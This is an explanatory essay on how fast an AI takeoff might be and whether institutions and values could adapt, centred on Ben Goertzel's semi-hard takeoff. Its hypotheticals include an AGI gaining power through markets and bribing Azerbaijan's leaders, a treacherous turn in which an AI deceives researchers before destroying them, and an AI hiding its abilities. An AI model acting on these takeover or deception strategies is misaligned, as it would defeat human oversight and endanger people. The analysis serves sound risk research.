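# Semi-hard and soft AI takeoff, and whether human institutions and values can adapt in time

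## What an AI takeoff is and how its speed is measured

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI that roughly matches people to AI far more capable than they are. Nobody has seen one, and guesses about how long it would last range from an afternoon to several decades. The length matters because laws, organisations, moral opinions and habits all take time to change. A country could debate a thirty-year takeoff through seven elections, but most people would hear about a weekend-long one only after it was over. It is harder to judge whether societies could adapt during a takeoff of a few years, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls semi-hard.

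A takeoff starts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, defines AGI in more economic terms, as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The takeoff ends at superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested a gap at least as wide as the one between a mouse and the most intelligent human. Defining either point differently makes the takeoff longer or shorter, even if the events are the same.

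### Good's argument

The case for expecting AGI to lead to superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can, and those machines would design still better ones. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation of the passage leaves out that proviso. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge included it in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but complained that Good had recognized the runaway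 process without exploring its most disturbing consequences.

Chalmers reconstructed the argument in three steps: there will be AI of human level; soon after, AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that, superintelligence. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones, such as a war, a loss of interest or active prevention. The argument is therefore compatible with a government halting the process, and also with almost any speed. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades and allows that years would be a reasonable guess, but he takes neither figure from Good.

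Any estimate of takeoff speed depends on an assumption about how much each improvement helps with the next. Chalmers quotes a 1996 example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading writer on AI risk. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research work, and AIs now do the research. After the first doubling, the researchers think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which point speed would have passed every finite level. Chalmers says that physical limits rule out infinite speed, but he sees little reason to think human brains are anywhere near those limits.

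The economist Robin Hanson disputed the proportionality in an email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). If the number of people working on computer hardware doubled next year, he wrote, he would not expect hardware's doubling time to halve. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument. That seems fair, but he thereby concedes the point about speed, because the reasoning that establishes Good's feedback loop does not show whether it would run quickly or slowly.

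### Where "hard" and "soft" come from

The same discussion spread the vocabulary. In his 1993 essay, Vinge had already described a change that might come "in the blink of an eye" and wondered what the world would look like a month or two, or a day or two, after the first superhuman machine, but he did not use the word "takeoff". Five years later Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), and then opened the discussion for two weeks to the Extropians, an email list of futurists.

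In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, posted on 12 September, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that enhancing human intelligence has "a relatively long takeoff time", since technology must improve minds before those minds can improve the technology. Four days later, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, distinguished three possible futures: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He didn't define either kind of takeoff, which suggests that he expected readers to understand the terms. The terms may well have been used earlier on the mailing list, but subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private. Vinge considered a very hard takeoff most likely, and ranked second a future with no singularity because programmers never learn to manage complexity.

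Yudkowsky told the list that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year after the AI he had in mind was running. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a soft takeoff would take "years", though people might dispute when it began and ended, and that a hard takeoff would take perhaps less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors. He likened the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake. He admitted in a 2008 interview that most of his friends found a hundred hours unbelievable. Orban (2024) published the interview after Vinge's death, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. Vinge took the figure seriously for two reasons. He drew an analogy with Stone Age humans, who changed other animals' surroundings far faster than natural selection could respond, and he recalled that the Slammer computer worm had reached nearly every vulnerable machine in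 about 20 minutes.

The terms became established during a long blog debate in late 2008, later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly, and Yudkowsky titled one of his posts "Hard Takeoff". Besides speed, much of the debate was about whether one team or one machine could outrun everyone else. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose group in the 1960s built computer tools in order to build better computer tools. The group gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not come to dominate. Hanson argued that it fell short because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended on how quickly a competitor's output feeds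 back into the competitor itself, and that this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

### Competing measures

Later writers mostly measure takeoff by how long it takes. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, gives two ranges of duration, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives three. AI Impacts, a research group on AI forecasting, lists Bostrom's three ranges but warns that people rarely specify what would count as a takeoff having happened. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano framed the dispute as one between a breakthrough inside a small group and a continuous acceleration spread across the economy, and proposed using world output rather than elapsed time to tell them apart.

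| Measure | Slow end | Middle | Fast end | A three-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong wiki | Soft: years or decades | – | Hard: minutes, days or months | Soft |
| Bostrom, via AI Impacts | Slow: decades or centuries | Moderate: months or years | Fast: minutes to days | Moderate |
| Vinge in 2005 | Soft: years | – | Hard: perhaps under 100 hours | Soft |
| Christiano | Slow: output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one | – | Fast: the one-year doubling comes first | Depends on output |

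The sources define these terms by different lengths of time. A six-month takeoff is hard by the wiki's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and Vinge's talk has no name for it. Adapting to a three-year takeoff is so different from adapting to a thirty-year one that the same word should not cover both. It is clearer to use "soft" for takeoffs that last many years or decades, "semi-hard" for a few years, and "hard" for minutes to months, though the wiki and Vinge both call a takeoff of a few years soft.

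Under Christiano's test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an unprecedented economic upheaval.

A slow takeoff could also feel sudden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* presents a simple case in which AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year and human output stays at 1, AI output is 1/81 four years before it matches human output. From that point, total output in successive years is 1.01, 1.04, 1.11, 1.33, 2 and 4. The rise from 2 to 4 is the first doubling within a year. Over the previous four years, output rose from 1.01 to 2, and ordinary growth in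 human output would bring that to more than a doubling. The path therefore counts as slow, although AI added less than 3% to output in the first of those four years and 50% in the last. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people. Output falls well short of doubling in the four years before that, so the takeoff counts as fast.

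Yudkowsky objects to using economic output to measure takeoff speed. In an exchange about Christiano's test, he argues that growth will stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everybody within seconds, so the statistics will never show a boom. He accepts calling that outcome fast, and the test classifies it that way too. But his scenario exposes a limitation of the measure. Output reflects AI that people have put to use, so a system improving inside a laboratory might barely affect it. This makes output more useful for judging whether societies will get practice with powerful AI before the most powerful kind arrives, but it could rise too late to serve as a warning.

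### Date, duration and shape

The word "slow" causes much confusion because people use it to describe when AGI arrives (the timeline), how long the takeoff lasts once it has begun, and whether its path is smooth or contains a jump. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* attributes some of this confusion to the fact that Christiano, who popularized "slow takeoff", happened to expect both a smooth path and a late arrival. The post's author had long taken the phrase to mean late arrival, and feared that policymakers would do the same.

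These properties can combine in any way. The post's author suspects that a smooth path would tend to take less calendar time, because AI would start speeding up AI research earlier. A commenter describes a takeoff that is late, smooth and short. Suppose that training larger models leads all the way to superintelligence but takes 10³⁴ arithmetical operations, which nobody can afford for decades, while the first AI able to transform the economy needs about a third as many. Progress would be smooth throughout, yet the two milestones would fall about a year apart. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of a model that measures takeoff by the share of jobs AI can do, compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

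Suppose AI reaches human level in January 2030 and is vastly superhuman by January 2033. The timeline is 2030 and the duration is three years, which makes the takeoff moderate by Bostrom's definition, soft by the wiki's and semi-hard by Goertzel's. If the dates were 2060 and 2063 instead, the labels would be the same, but societies would have thirty more years to prepare. Takeoffs with the same dates can also differ in shape. Ability might rise by similar steps every quarter, or stall until late 2032 and then jump.

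Applying Christiano's test to these dates requires output figures, because AI systems with the same abilities on the same dates could produce either a slow or a fast takeoff. Suppose businesses adopt AI widely from 2029, and world output grows 19% a year and has doubled by January 2033. If it then doubles again within the following year, the takeoff is slow. Suppose instead that firms hesitate or the laboratories keep their best systems to themselves, so output grows 3% a year and is only 13% higher after the same four years. If it then doubles within a year, the takeoff is fast. In the slow case, unlike the fast one, hundreds of millions of people would already have worked with AI before the one-year doubling.

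### What it would mean to adapt

Institutions adapt by changing their rules, agencies and training to work under new conditions. Their response time, measured from noticing a problem to acting on it effectively, can be compared with the duration of a takeoff. Passing a statute is not an effective response if the agency has no staff who can check whether companies obey it. Sarma and colleagues recommend contingency plans with triggers agreed in advance, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. They concede that much of this preparation may come too late if AGI arrives within one to four years.

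One commenter on the "slow takeoff" post would rather measure takeoff from when senior officials realize what is coming to when AI systems could take over if they acted together. In the 2030–2033 example, officials who realize this in mid-2032 have at most six months before AI is vastly superhuman, however gradual the earlier years were.

In the 1998 discussion, Hal Finney imagined laboratories producing ideas far faster than society could absorb them, causing a "social shear" in which some people race ahead, others hang back and others try to hold things together. Hanson answered that economies have long had more ideas than anyone can implement, and that the rate of absorption limits growth. His answer is reassuring as long as further progress depends on society absorbing earlier ideas, but a laboratory whose AI mainly improves the next AI depends on that much less.

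Values are what people approve of, which might include an AI deciding a custody case or owning property. A parliament can change the law on a given day, while approval shifts across millions of people at different rates. Vinge thought in 1993 that the lag for new ideas had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination with age. He meant the time radical ideas take to become familiar, and familiarity is easier to achieve than approval. How values change matters as well as how fast. People might come to accept AI judges after years of living with them and arguing about them, or because persuasive AI systems talked them into it, and an opinion poll could show the same result in both cases.

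Psychological adaptation concerns habits, trust and the sense of self. A health regulator may license a diagnostic AI, and patients may approve of it, while doctors are still learning when to overrule it. The sense of self could be slower to adjust. Vinge wrote that superhuman minds would contradict "some of our most deeply held notions of being", referring to minds that can copy themselves, merge and change size. In 2008 Orban suggested to him that human adaptability is finite, so faster change is harder to keep up with. Vinge recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec was unworried by this in 1982, because he expected the transition to be smooth for anyone who took part and fully intended to take part himself. Vinge was unsettled by the possibility that one segment of society might manage this and move away from everyone else.

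## Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff

Ben Goertzel has been trying to build AGI for decades, and a book he co-edited in the 2000s helped give the field its name. He expects AI to far surpass human intelligence and mostly looks forward to it. In his 2014 blog post *Semihard Takeoff*, he predicted that an AGI would take a few years to get from slightly below human level to massively superhuman, with people and institutions involved throughout.

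### Why years and not minutes

Goertzel thinks an intelligence explosion is probable, but he rejects a hard takeoff that happens in about five minutes, as a subhuman system rewrites its own code or takes over more and more hardware. He objects only to the speed, because the people running the system would probably notice it ordering hardware for itself, using the network strangely or showing new patterns of memory use.

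One reader replied in the comments that large AI systems run for months, often with nobody watching overnight, and that a memory monitor shows only a squiggly line. Researchers who wanted a runaway AI would also leave it running. And although an alert operator might interrupt a five-minute takeoff, that doesn't show that an uninterrupted one would take years. Another commenter argued that a program can't gain information just by rewriting itself, so it has to improve by acquiring hardware and learning from its surroundings. That would slow a takeoff, but a program can also become faster, or search further ahead, without gaining information.

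Goertzel's positive argument for a takeoff lasting a few years is that an AGI of roughly human ability that wanted power would consider a sudden grab too risky. It would do better to make money on the financial markets, pay people to work for it and spend the proceeds on research into its own intelligence. The length of the takeoff would then depend on how long this took, which he doesn't try to calculate. He does imagine an AGI going from toddler level to human level in five years and to superhuman level in five more, but only to point out that even this would be sudden on the scale of human history.

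### How an AGI becomes hard to remove

An early AGI might not need a strategy for gaining power. Goertzel argues that once such systems can do very useful work, governments and companies will push to use them as fully as possible, for economic gain and for scientific and media prestige. The AGI still needs human cooperation at this stage, and the institutions that use it provide that cooperation. Its intelligence and power grow together until nobody can feasibly get rid of it.

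In his example, an AGI that has grown rich trading futures buys off the leaders of Azerbaijan and makes the country its nuclear-armed base. Azerbaijan attacks nobody and prospers by selling software and patenting inventions. Goertzel doubts that the United States would risk a world war to destroy it, so the AGI keeps improving itself at its own pace.

Goertzel considers only one countermeasure, a nuclear strike. But an AGI that trades futures needs exchanges, most of which would be in other countries, and it needs chips to grow, so sanctions might hurt it long before anyone considered a strike. His general mechanism is more convincing than his example because it doesn't require a defended base. For example, a bank that has replaced its analysts with an AI system can't quickly switch it off, even if nobody is defending it.

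### Where he puts the danger

Goertzel worries most about the stage when AGI is close to human level and still needs people to get things done. He expects it to do what certain people want in return for what it wants, and some people want things that are very destructive to others. He regards this as a known risk because human selfishness is well established, whereas he calls the extermination of humanity by an advanced AGI "a wild speculation". He would trust a well-designed, self-improving AGI more than a national government with the smartest near-human one.

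Readers objected to both halves of this. One suggested that organisations concerned with human extinction neglect the risk of powerful people misusing AI because such misuse probably wouldn't kill everybody. Another thought the argument relied heavily on the phrase "well-designed". An AI's real aim might be, for example, to maximise the number of smiling faces. While weak, it would please its researchers by doing well on their problems. Around human level it would lie to them, because they could still shut it down. Once strong enough, it would wipe them out and fill the universe with faces. If this is possible, years of friendly cooperation with a near-human AGI would be poor evidence of how it would behave later.

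Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn. Goertzel responded in *Superintelligence* (Goertzel, 2015), a review with the same main title as Bostrom's book. He conceded that nobody can rule out such a turn, but saw no reason to think it especially likely, and suggested studying the conditions for it in AIs below human level. A takeoff of several years would leave more time for such experiments than one of five minutes.

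In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira for the Doom Debates episode *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel again placed the greatest risks between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when many people would be trying to use such systems for their own ends. A longer takeoff gives institutions more time to respond, but it may also prolong the stage he fears most.

### Why he thinks nobody can stop it

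According to the 2014 post, only a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship, or a war that destroyed modern society, could prevent a semi-hard takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt had already given the argument in more detail in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012). They divide the future into the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that convinces the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI is within reach.

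Before that moment, they argue, a ban would fail because AI is too valuable and AGI too hard to define. Regulators would have to decide how clever a call-centre chatbot or a cleaning robot may become before it counts as a step towards AGI, and a workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently failed to agree on rigorous tests. After it, some countries might ban the technology, but others would keep developing it. Developers would make rapid progress while diplomats were still negotiating, and a secret AGI programme would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban could make matters worse by moving the work to countries less concerned with ethics.

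Goertzel and Pitt allow one exception, which is that governments might have time to build a treaty system like the one for nuclear weapons if severe technical bottlenecks held AGI back after the Sputnik moment. So they agree that a slower transition would help institutions, but don't expect it to be slow enough. Their reasoning is stronger against a complete ban than against narrower measures, because a rule on who may use AI in weapons, or a duty to report very large computing projects, doesn't require anyone to say where ordinary AI ends and AGI begins.

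### Building in the delay

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt recommend that developers try to make the early stages of self-improvement "occur relatively slowly and with rich human involvement". Developers would avoid letting an AGI improve itself in isolation and would give it a strong motivation to consult people and other AGIs before changing its own code. The authors note that this is almost the opposite of "AI boxing", in which developers confine a system and limit its contact with the world. They accept that consultation may slow the AGI down, but think the lower risk is worth it.

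They also want a community of AGIs with similar ethics, whose members could correct one that went astray. They concede that this offers no protection if one member undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics change, since the others could not respond. A single member of a large network would find it difficult to seize all the others' resources, which might help, but only if the others had time to react.

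They also recommend starting serious work on AGI before hardware improves, arguing that the same design would develop more slowly on the computers of 2012 than on those of 2022. By this reasoning, an AGI built later would leave less time for adaptation. By 2026 Goertzel expected AGI in about 2029, when it would run on hardware seventeen years newer than that of 2012.

The paper's most drastic proposal for gaining time is an "AGI Nanny", which Goertzel also proposed that year in a separate paper as an "AI nanny". This would be an AGI of at least human intelligence, with the power to watch and police the world but no inclination to transform or copy itself. It would leave most science alone but forcibly prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Once people understood AGI and its ethics well enough, it would give up control. Goertzel and Pitt say they don't know how a nanny could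 come to power ethically, or whether it would behave as planned. They add that it might be no easier to build than a rapidly self-improving AGI, and that a team working on one could end up racing a less patient team that had copied its code.

In 2015 Goertzel still defended the idea of an AI nanny. He admitted that it would be a police state of sorts, but thought compassionate ethics and an end to material scarcity would make it very different from those in history. He also thought it could arguably manage the transition much better than "human beings or purely human institutions". If so, the best way to give human institutions more time is to hand their hardest task, managing the transition, to an AI. The nanny also could not slow the approach to AGI, because it would itself have to be an AI of at least human level.

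### Gradual in form, rapid in time

In the 2015 review, Goertzel agreed with Bostrom that the gap between human-level and radically superhuman AGI would more likely last years than decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later, in 2045, and Goertzel expected the gap to be significantly shorter.

He then distinguished the pace of the change from its form. People may prefer a transition from human to posthuman intelligence that is gradual in form "even if fairly rapid temporally". In evolution, early primates became humans gradually, through many intermediate creatures, whereas mammals replaced the dinosaurs fairly suddenly. People might move gradually from brain implants and closer links with machines to uploading (copying a mind into a computer), with each stage resembling the one before. Goertzel said he would like this to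 happen but that there were no guarantees.

He credited Kurzweil with the idea that a "machine takeover" looks different if people themselves are becoming the machines, slowly enough to feel that they are passing into a new kind of humanity. Goertzel repeats this almost word for word in his 2024 book, *The Consciousness Explosion*. The idea depends on the change being slow enough, but he doesn't say how slow that is. Someone who goes through ten modest upgrades in ten years can get used to each of them. If the same ten come within ten months, each step is just as small, but there is much less time to get used to it.

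The AI researcher Hugo de Garis raises a more basic difficulty, which Goertzel discusses in the review. De Garis argues that machines could eventually do so much more thinking than brains that any hybrid of the two must either hold back its machine part or become essentially nonhuman, with the human part contributing perhaps a quadrillionth of the thought. Goertzel concedes that the argument has some merit, but replies that humans haven't made ants obsolete and that people may still play an important role in how superintelligence begins. The second reply is stronger, because ants have survived without having any say in where humans build.

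### The 2026 estimate

Goertzel gave Shapira a shorter timeline than he had given in 2014. He expected AGI in about 2029, possibly as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. He expected a massive increase in capability within six to twelve months after that, and a system far beyond human level in another one or two years, though he said it could happen faster. This is partly a return to an older view, since he recalled leaning towards "foom" when Kurzweil published his forecast in 2005.

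Goertzel argues that existing programs waste so much computing power that a human-level AGI should be able to make itself ten or a hundred times more efficient just by rewriting its code. Meanwhile, it would be adapting chip factories to its needs, which might bring roughly another hundredfold gain after a year or two. The only reason he gives for expecting the software stage to take months instead of a week is that the AGI might be a little tentative about altering itself, as he would be if he could upgrade his own brain with a soldering iron.

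| Text | Interval | Goertzel's estimate | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with Pitt, 2012 | Early self-improvement | None | Developers design the AGI to consult people |
| Blog post, 2014 | Slightly subhuman to massively superhuman | A few years | The AGI needs money and human help |
| Review of Bostrom, 2015 | Human level to singularity | Significantly under 16 years | – |
| Interview, 2026 | Human level to significantly superhuman | 6–12 months | The AGI's own caution |
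| Interview, 2026 | From there to far beyond human | 1–2 years | Changes to chip production |

The stages in the 2026 account total between eighteen months and three years, which still roughly fits "a few years". In the 2014 account, the AGI had to work through markets and institutions, which would take time whatever it wanted. The speed of the first stage now depends on the AGI's temperament instead.

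Goertzel's own project suggests that developers can't take such caution for granted. His team has built an experimental agent, OmegaClaw, that can rewrite its code while talking to a user, and it has occasionally broken itself by doing so. The team then changed the design so that the agent tries each modification on a clone first. OmegaClaw is nowhere near AGI, so this shows only that a self-modifying system may not be careful until someone makes it so. Goertzel also told Shapira he had convinced himself mathematically that a sufficiently capable AGI could keep its goals stable while modifying itself, but that one barely at human level could not, because it can't predict the effects of its changes well enough. An early AGI would therefore have good reason to be careful but would be bad at judging which changes were safe.

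Goertzel says caution would become a handicap if an American AI and a Chinese AI each had to modify itself faster than the other. A cautious takeoff is therefore hard to reconcile with his argument against bans, which is that countries will press ahead because they fear losing out to competitors. If they compete that hard to build AGI, they will probably also be tempted to rush its upgrades. He estimates that without caution, an AGI could become significantly superhuman in about a week, which is a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition.

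Goertzel's answer is decentralisation. He would rather see many groups around the world pursue their own aims with human-level AGI than have Trump, Xi and Putin control one apiece. That might prevent a single government from dominating, but it also gives more groups a reason to hurry, and Goertzel might be one of those hurrying. When Shapira asked whether he would turn a dial that doubled the speed of everybody's AI research, he said he would, because he expected his own group to get there first in any case, though he would have preferred a dial that distinguished between developers.

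### Taking part without having a say

In Goertzel's 2014 scenario, Azerbaijan's leaders sell their country's protection to the AGI, employees carry out its instructions, and customers buy its products. These people influence the outcome only if they can change it by refusing. The leaders have that power at first because the AGI needs a place to operate, but they lose it once the AGI can manage without them. An individual employee has much less power, since the AGI can hire someone else. People in other countries may have none, although the outcome will affect them too.

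The consultation that Goertzel and Pitt proposed would give people more than this, because advisers would have real influence over an AGI that sought human advice before each change to itself and could be persuaded to drop the change. But developers would have to build the AGI that way and keep it that way while less scrupulous competitors saved time by leaving people out. Goertzel doesn't assume in his later forecasts that developers will do this.

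The 2026 figures also shorten the period in which people can bargain. If AGI arrived in January 2029, the five years in Goertzel's 2014 illustration would last until 2034. On the newer estimate, the system would be significantly superhuman by January 2030 at the latest, before the Congress elected in November 2028 finished its term. People would keep some leverage after that, since an AGI that wants new chips needs factories that people own and run. But a company or government facing a system much cleverer than its negotiators is in a weaker position than the one Goertzel described in 2014, when an AGI of about human ability had to offer something in return for help.

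One could infer from Goertzel's work that AI will be setting the direction before human psychology has changed, but he doesn't say so in the 2012 paper, the 2014 post, the 2015 review or the forecast he gave Shapira. The passage about people becoming machines in his 2024 book imagines the two changes happening together. The best support for the inference is a remark in the 2014 post that confused human motives and erratic human judgment would give an early AGI plenty of chances to embed itself in society. On that account, the AGI would establish itself among people who think much as they do now. The inference also assumes that minds change more slowly than the AGI's power grows, and Goertzel offers no evidence on how fast minds change.

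## Why a slower transition should leave time to adapt

If minds and institutions change at roughly the same pace however fast AI advances, people should cope better with a slower takeoff. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, lists a version of this among the grounds for optimism. According to this argument, advanced AI needs huge, specialised computing facilities that take years to build, so there will be no fast takeoff, and society will have time to observe the early signs of AGI, debate them and respond.

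Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Adapting takes a certain amount of human time, which nobody can compress very much.
2. A slow takeoff supplies that time and a fast one doesn't.
3. People would use the time to adapt.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. A country could have twenty years to adapt and waste them, or it could get through a very fast change because it had agreed beforehand what to do.

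### Why human time is hard to compress

If thought, conversation, elections and laboratory work all ran ten times faster, the same events would happen in the same order and nobody would feel rushed. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI would instead speed up technology while leaving people much as they are, which has the same effect as slowing people down. They imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 with all the same technology, but with everybody awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. That is a tenth of a normal waking day, so an official who would have spent a forty-hour week on the safety of a new drug would have four hours.

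The factor of ten matches their forecast that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological development in less than a decade. At that speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course. This is a guess about something that didn't happen, but he was well placed to make it.

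Some institutional delay has nothing to do with how fast people think. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that advisers to the FDA, the American drug regulator, met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced. The reason may be that the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If so, the rule explains about half the wait, and legislators could shorten the notice period at any time.

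Learning from experience is much harder to speed up. Bostrom suggests that when a problem requires experience, how many years people have had may matter more than how clever they are. In his example, a new weapon gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The world would need time before the weapon arrived to get out of the habit of war, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting one another. Similarly, if a school system replaces six-year-olds' teachers with AI tutors, even the best researchers will have to wait twelve years to find out how those children turn out at eighteen.

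### What politics could do at each speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how political processes could adapt during a takeoff lasting decades or centuries. Governments could try one approach after another, and there would be time to train new kinds of expert. People who were losing out could organise campaigns, and rival countries could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them. Governments could also build more secure infrastructure or set up close surveillance of AI researchers if these proved necessary. Bostrom expects most earlier preparations to become obsolete, because people would find better solutions along the way.

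Almost none of this is possible in a takeoff lasting minutes, hours or days, and people might lose before they noticed anything unusual. At the slower end of that range, somebody might manage an action like opening the nuclear suitcase, if it was simple or planned in advance. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper on states' obligation to regulate AI, likewise argues that unless people had already solved the problem of keeping an AGI under human control, a fast takeoff would leave them very little time to do so.

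Bostrom's middle range of months or years includes Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff. People would have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation, test different approaches or solve complicated coordination problems. They could apply existing systems to the new task, but Bostrom thinks they couldn't develop new political systems, surveillance regimes or network security protocols. That claim seems too strong for a takeoff lasting several years. The United States opened NASA within a year of Sputnik's launch, though it built NASA largely from an existing agency, which partly supports Bostrom.

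He also expects a takeoff of this length to be turbulent. If large numbers of cheap digital workers entered the labour market over a few years, laid-off people might protest in large numbers and demand higher unemployment benefits, a guaranteed living wage or a tax on employers who used the new workers. The upheaval could ruin a careful response, or it could allow measures that would not pass in calmer times. But any relief would not last unless its supporters could build it into permanent power structures. Small groups might also gain far more influence than usual.

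Extra time therefore doesn't help in proportion to its length. Bostrom remarks that the risk in a fast takeoff might hardly depend on whether it takes twenty milliseconds or twenty hours, because preparation is what matters. A takeoff lasting five years would allow an election or two, several budgets and some legislation. Twenty years would allow a government to see how the legislation worked and revise it. Even that may not be enough. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) calls ten or twenty years a short time in practical terms, given how many sectors AI would affect.

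Bostrom considers a slow takeoff improbable. If he is right, the conditions that would most help politics are unlikely to occur. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on speed, reconstructs his reasoning in ten steps and finds it unconvincing.

### Time that nobody notices

People can start adapting to a long takeoff only once they realise it is happening. Bostrom thinks news of a slow takeoff would get out, but that a small group of insiders might keep a takeoff secret if it lasted only months or years.

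*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post summarising the two men's debate, illustrates how a gradual takeoff could look sudden even without secrecy. Suppose that an AI's effective IQ triples every year, but that people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it rises from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it rises from 66 to 200, everything in society changes. (IQ doesn't really multiply like this, but the example doesn't need it to.)

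The AI might also hide its progress. In the post's other example, an AI that wants to destroy humanity has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months. It needs an IQ of 800 to build the weapon, so it has to wait a year. Its best strategy is to seem less intelligent than it is until then, so observers would see progress slow down just before the disaster.

Slow physical work could give people time to adapt even if AI's intelligence rose quickly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) argues that anyone who expects a fast takeoff through physical inventions must explain how the AI would quickly complete the necessary experiments and avoid delays at chokepoints. An AI that has thought of ten thousand possible drugs still has to test them. The paper makes an exception for digital work, where tests can be fast and there may be no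 chokepoints, but it argues that even there greater intelligence can multiply the speed only up to a limit. Drug regulators could therefore have years to respond, while people defending computer networks might have days.

It is less clear whether slow adoption would help governments keep up. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI's abilities might grow faster than governments can track, even while the wider economy adopts it slowly. People who expect a gradual takeoff generally think that ability and adoption will advance together, whereas those who expect a rapid one think ability could advance faster than adoption. If it did, officials who tracked adoption would be warned as late as those who tracked economic output.

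### How far an ability grows before a response lands

If an AI ability doubles every *d* months and an institution takes *L* months to respond effectively, the ability will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/d) by the time the response takes effect.

The EU AI Act entered into force roughly 39 months after the European Commission proposed it, which gives *L* = 39. Over that time, the ability would grow about 48-fold if it doubled every seven months (about 5.6 doublings) and about 860-fold if it doubled every four months (9.75 doublings). Both doubling times are close to published estimates for the length of task that AI systems can complete.

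| Response time | Growth if the ability doubles every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 39 months | 9.5-fold | 48-fold | 860-fold |

Only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters, so halving governments' response time has the same effect as making AI's doubling time twice as long. Either would reduce the 860-fold growth to about 29-fold, though the two are politically different.

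The formula also assumes a steady doubling time, but in an intelligence explosion each doubling would take less time than the last. If the first doubling took seven months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the ability would grow about 210-fold in 39 months instead of 48-fold.

None of these figures measures harm. If AI systems progress from one-hour to 48-hour tasks, there is no reason to expect 48 times as many accidents. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use "control lag" to describe when important changes to deployed systems come faster than people can assess them and respond adequately. They stress that lag alone doesn't show that safeguards have failed. Existing restrictions may already cover the change, a better model doesn't automatically get wider permissions, and a company can postpone deployment until the safeguards are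 ready. A law can also cover systems built after it was drafted, just as existing speed limits apply to new cars.

Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability-control gap" as AI's consequential capabilities minus society's capacity to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt them. They warn against taking the subtraction literally, because the two quantities have no common scale. Even with a common scale, a widening gap might stay safe for some time, while a constant gap might already be dangerous.

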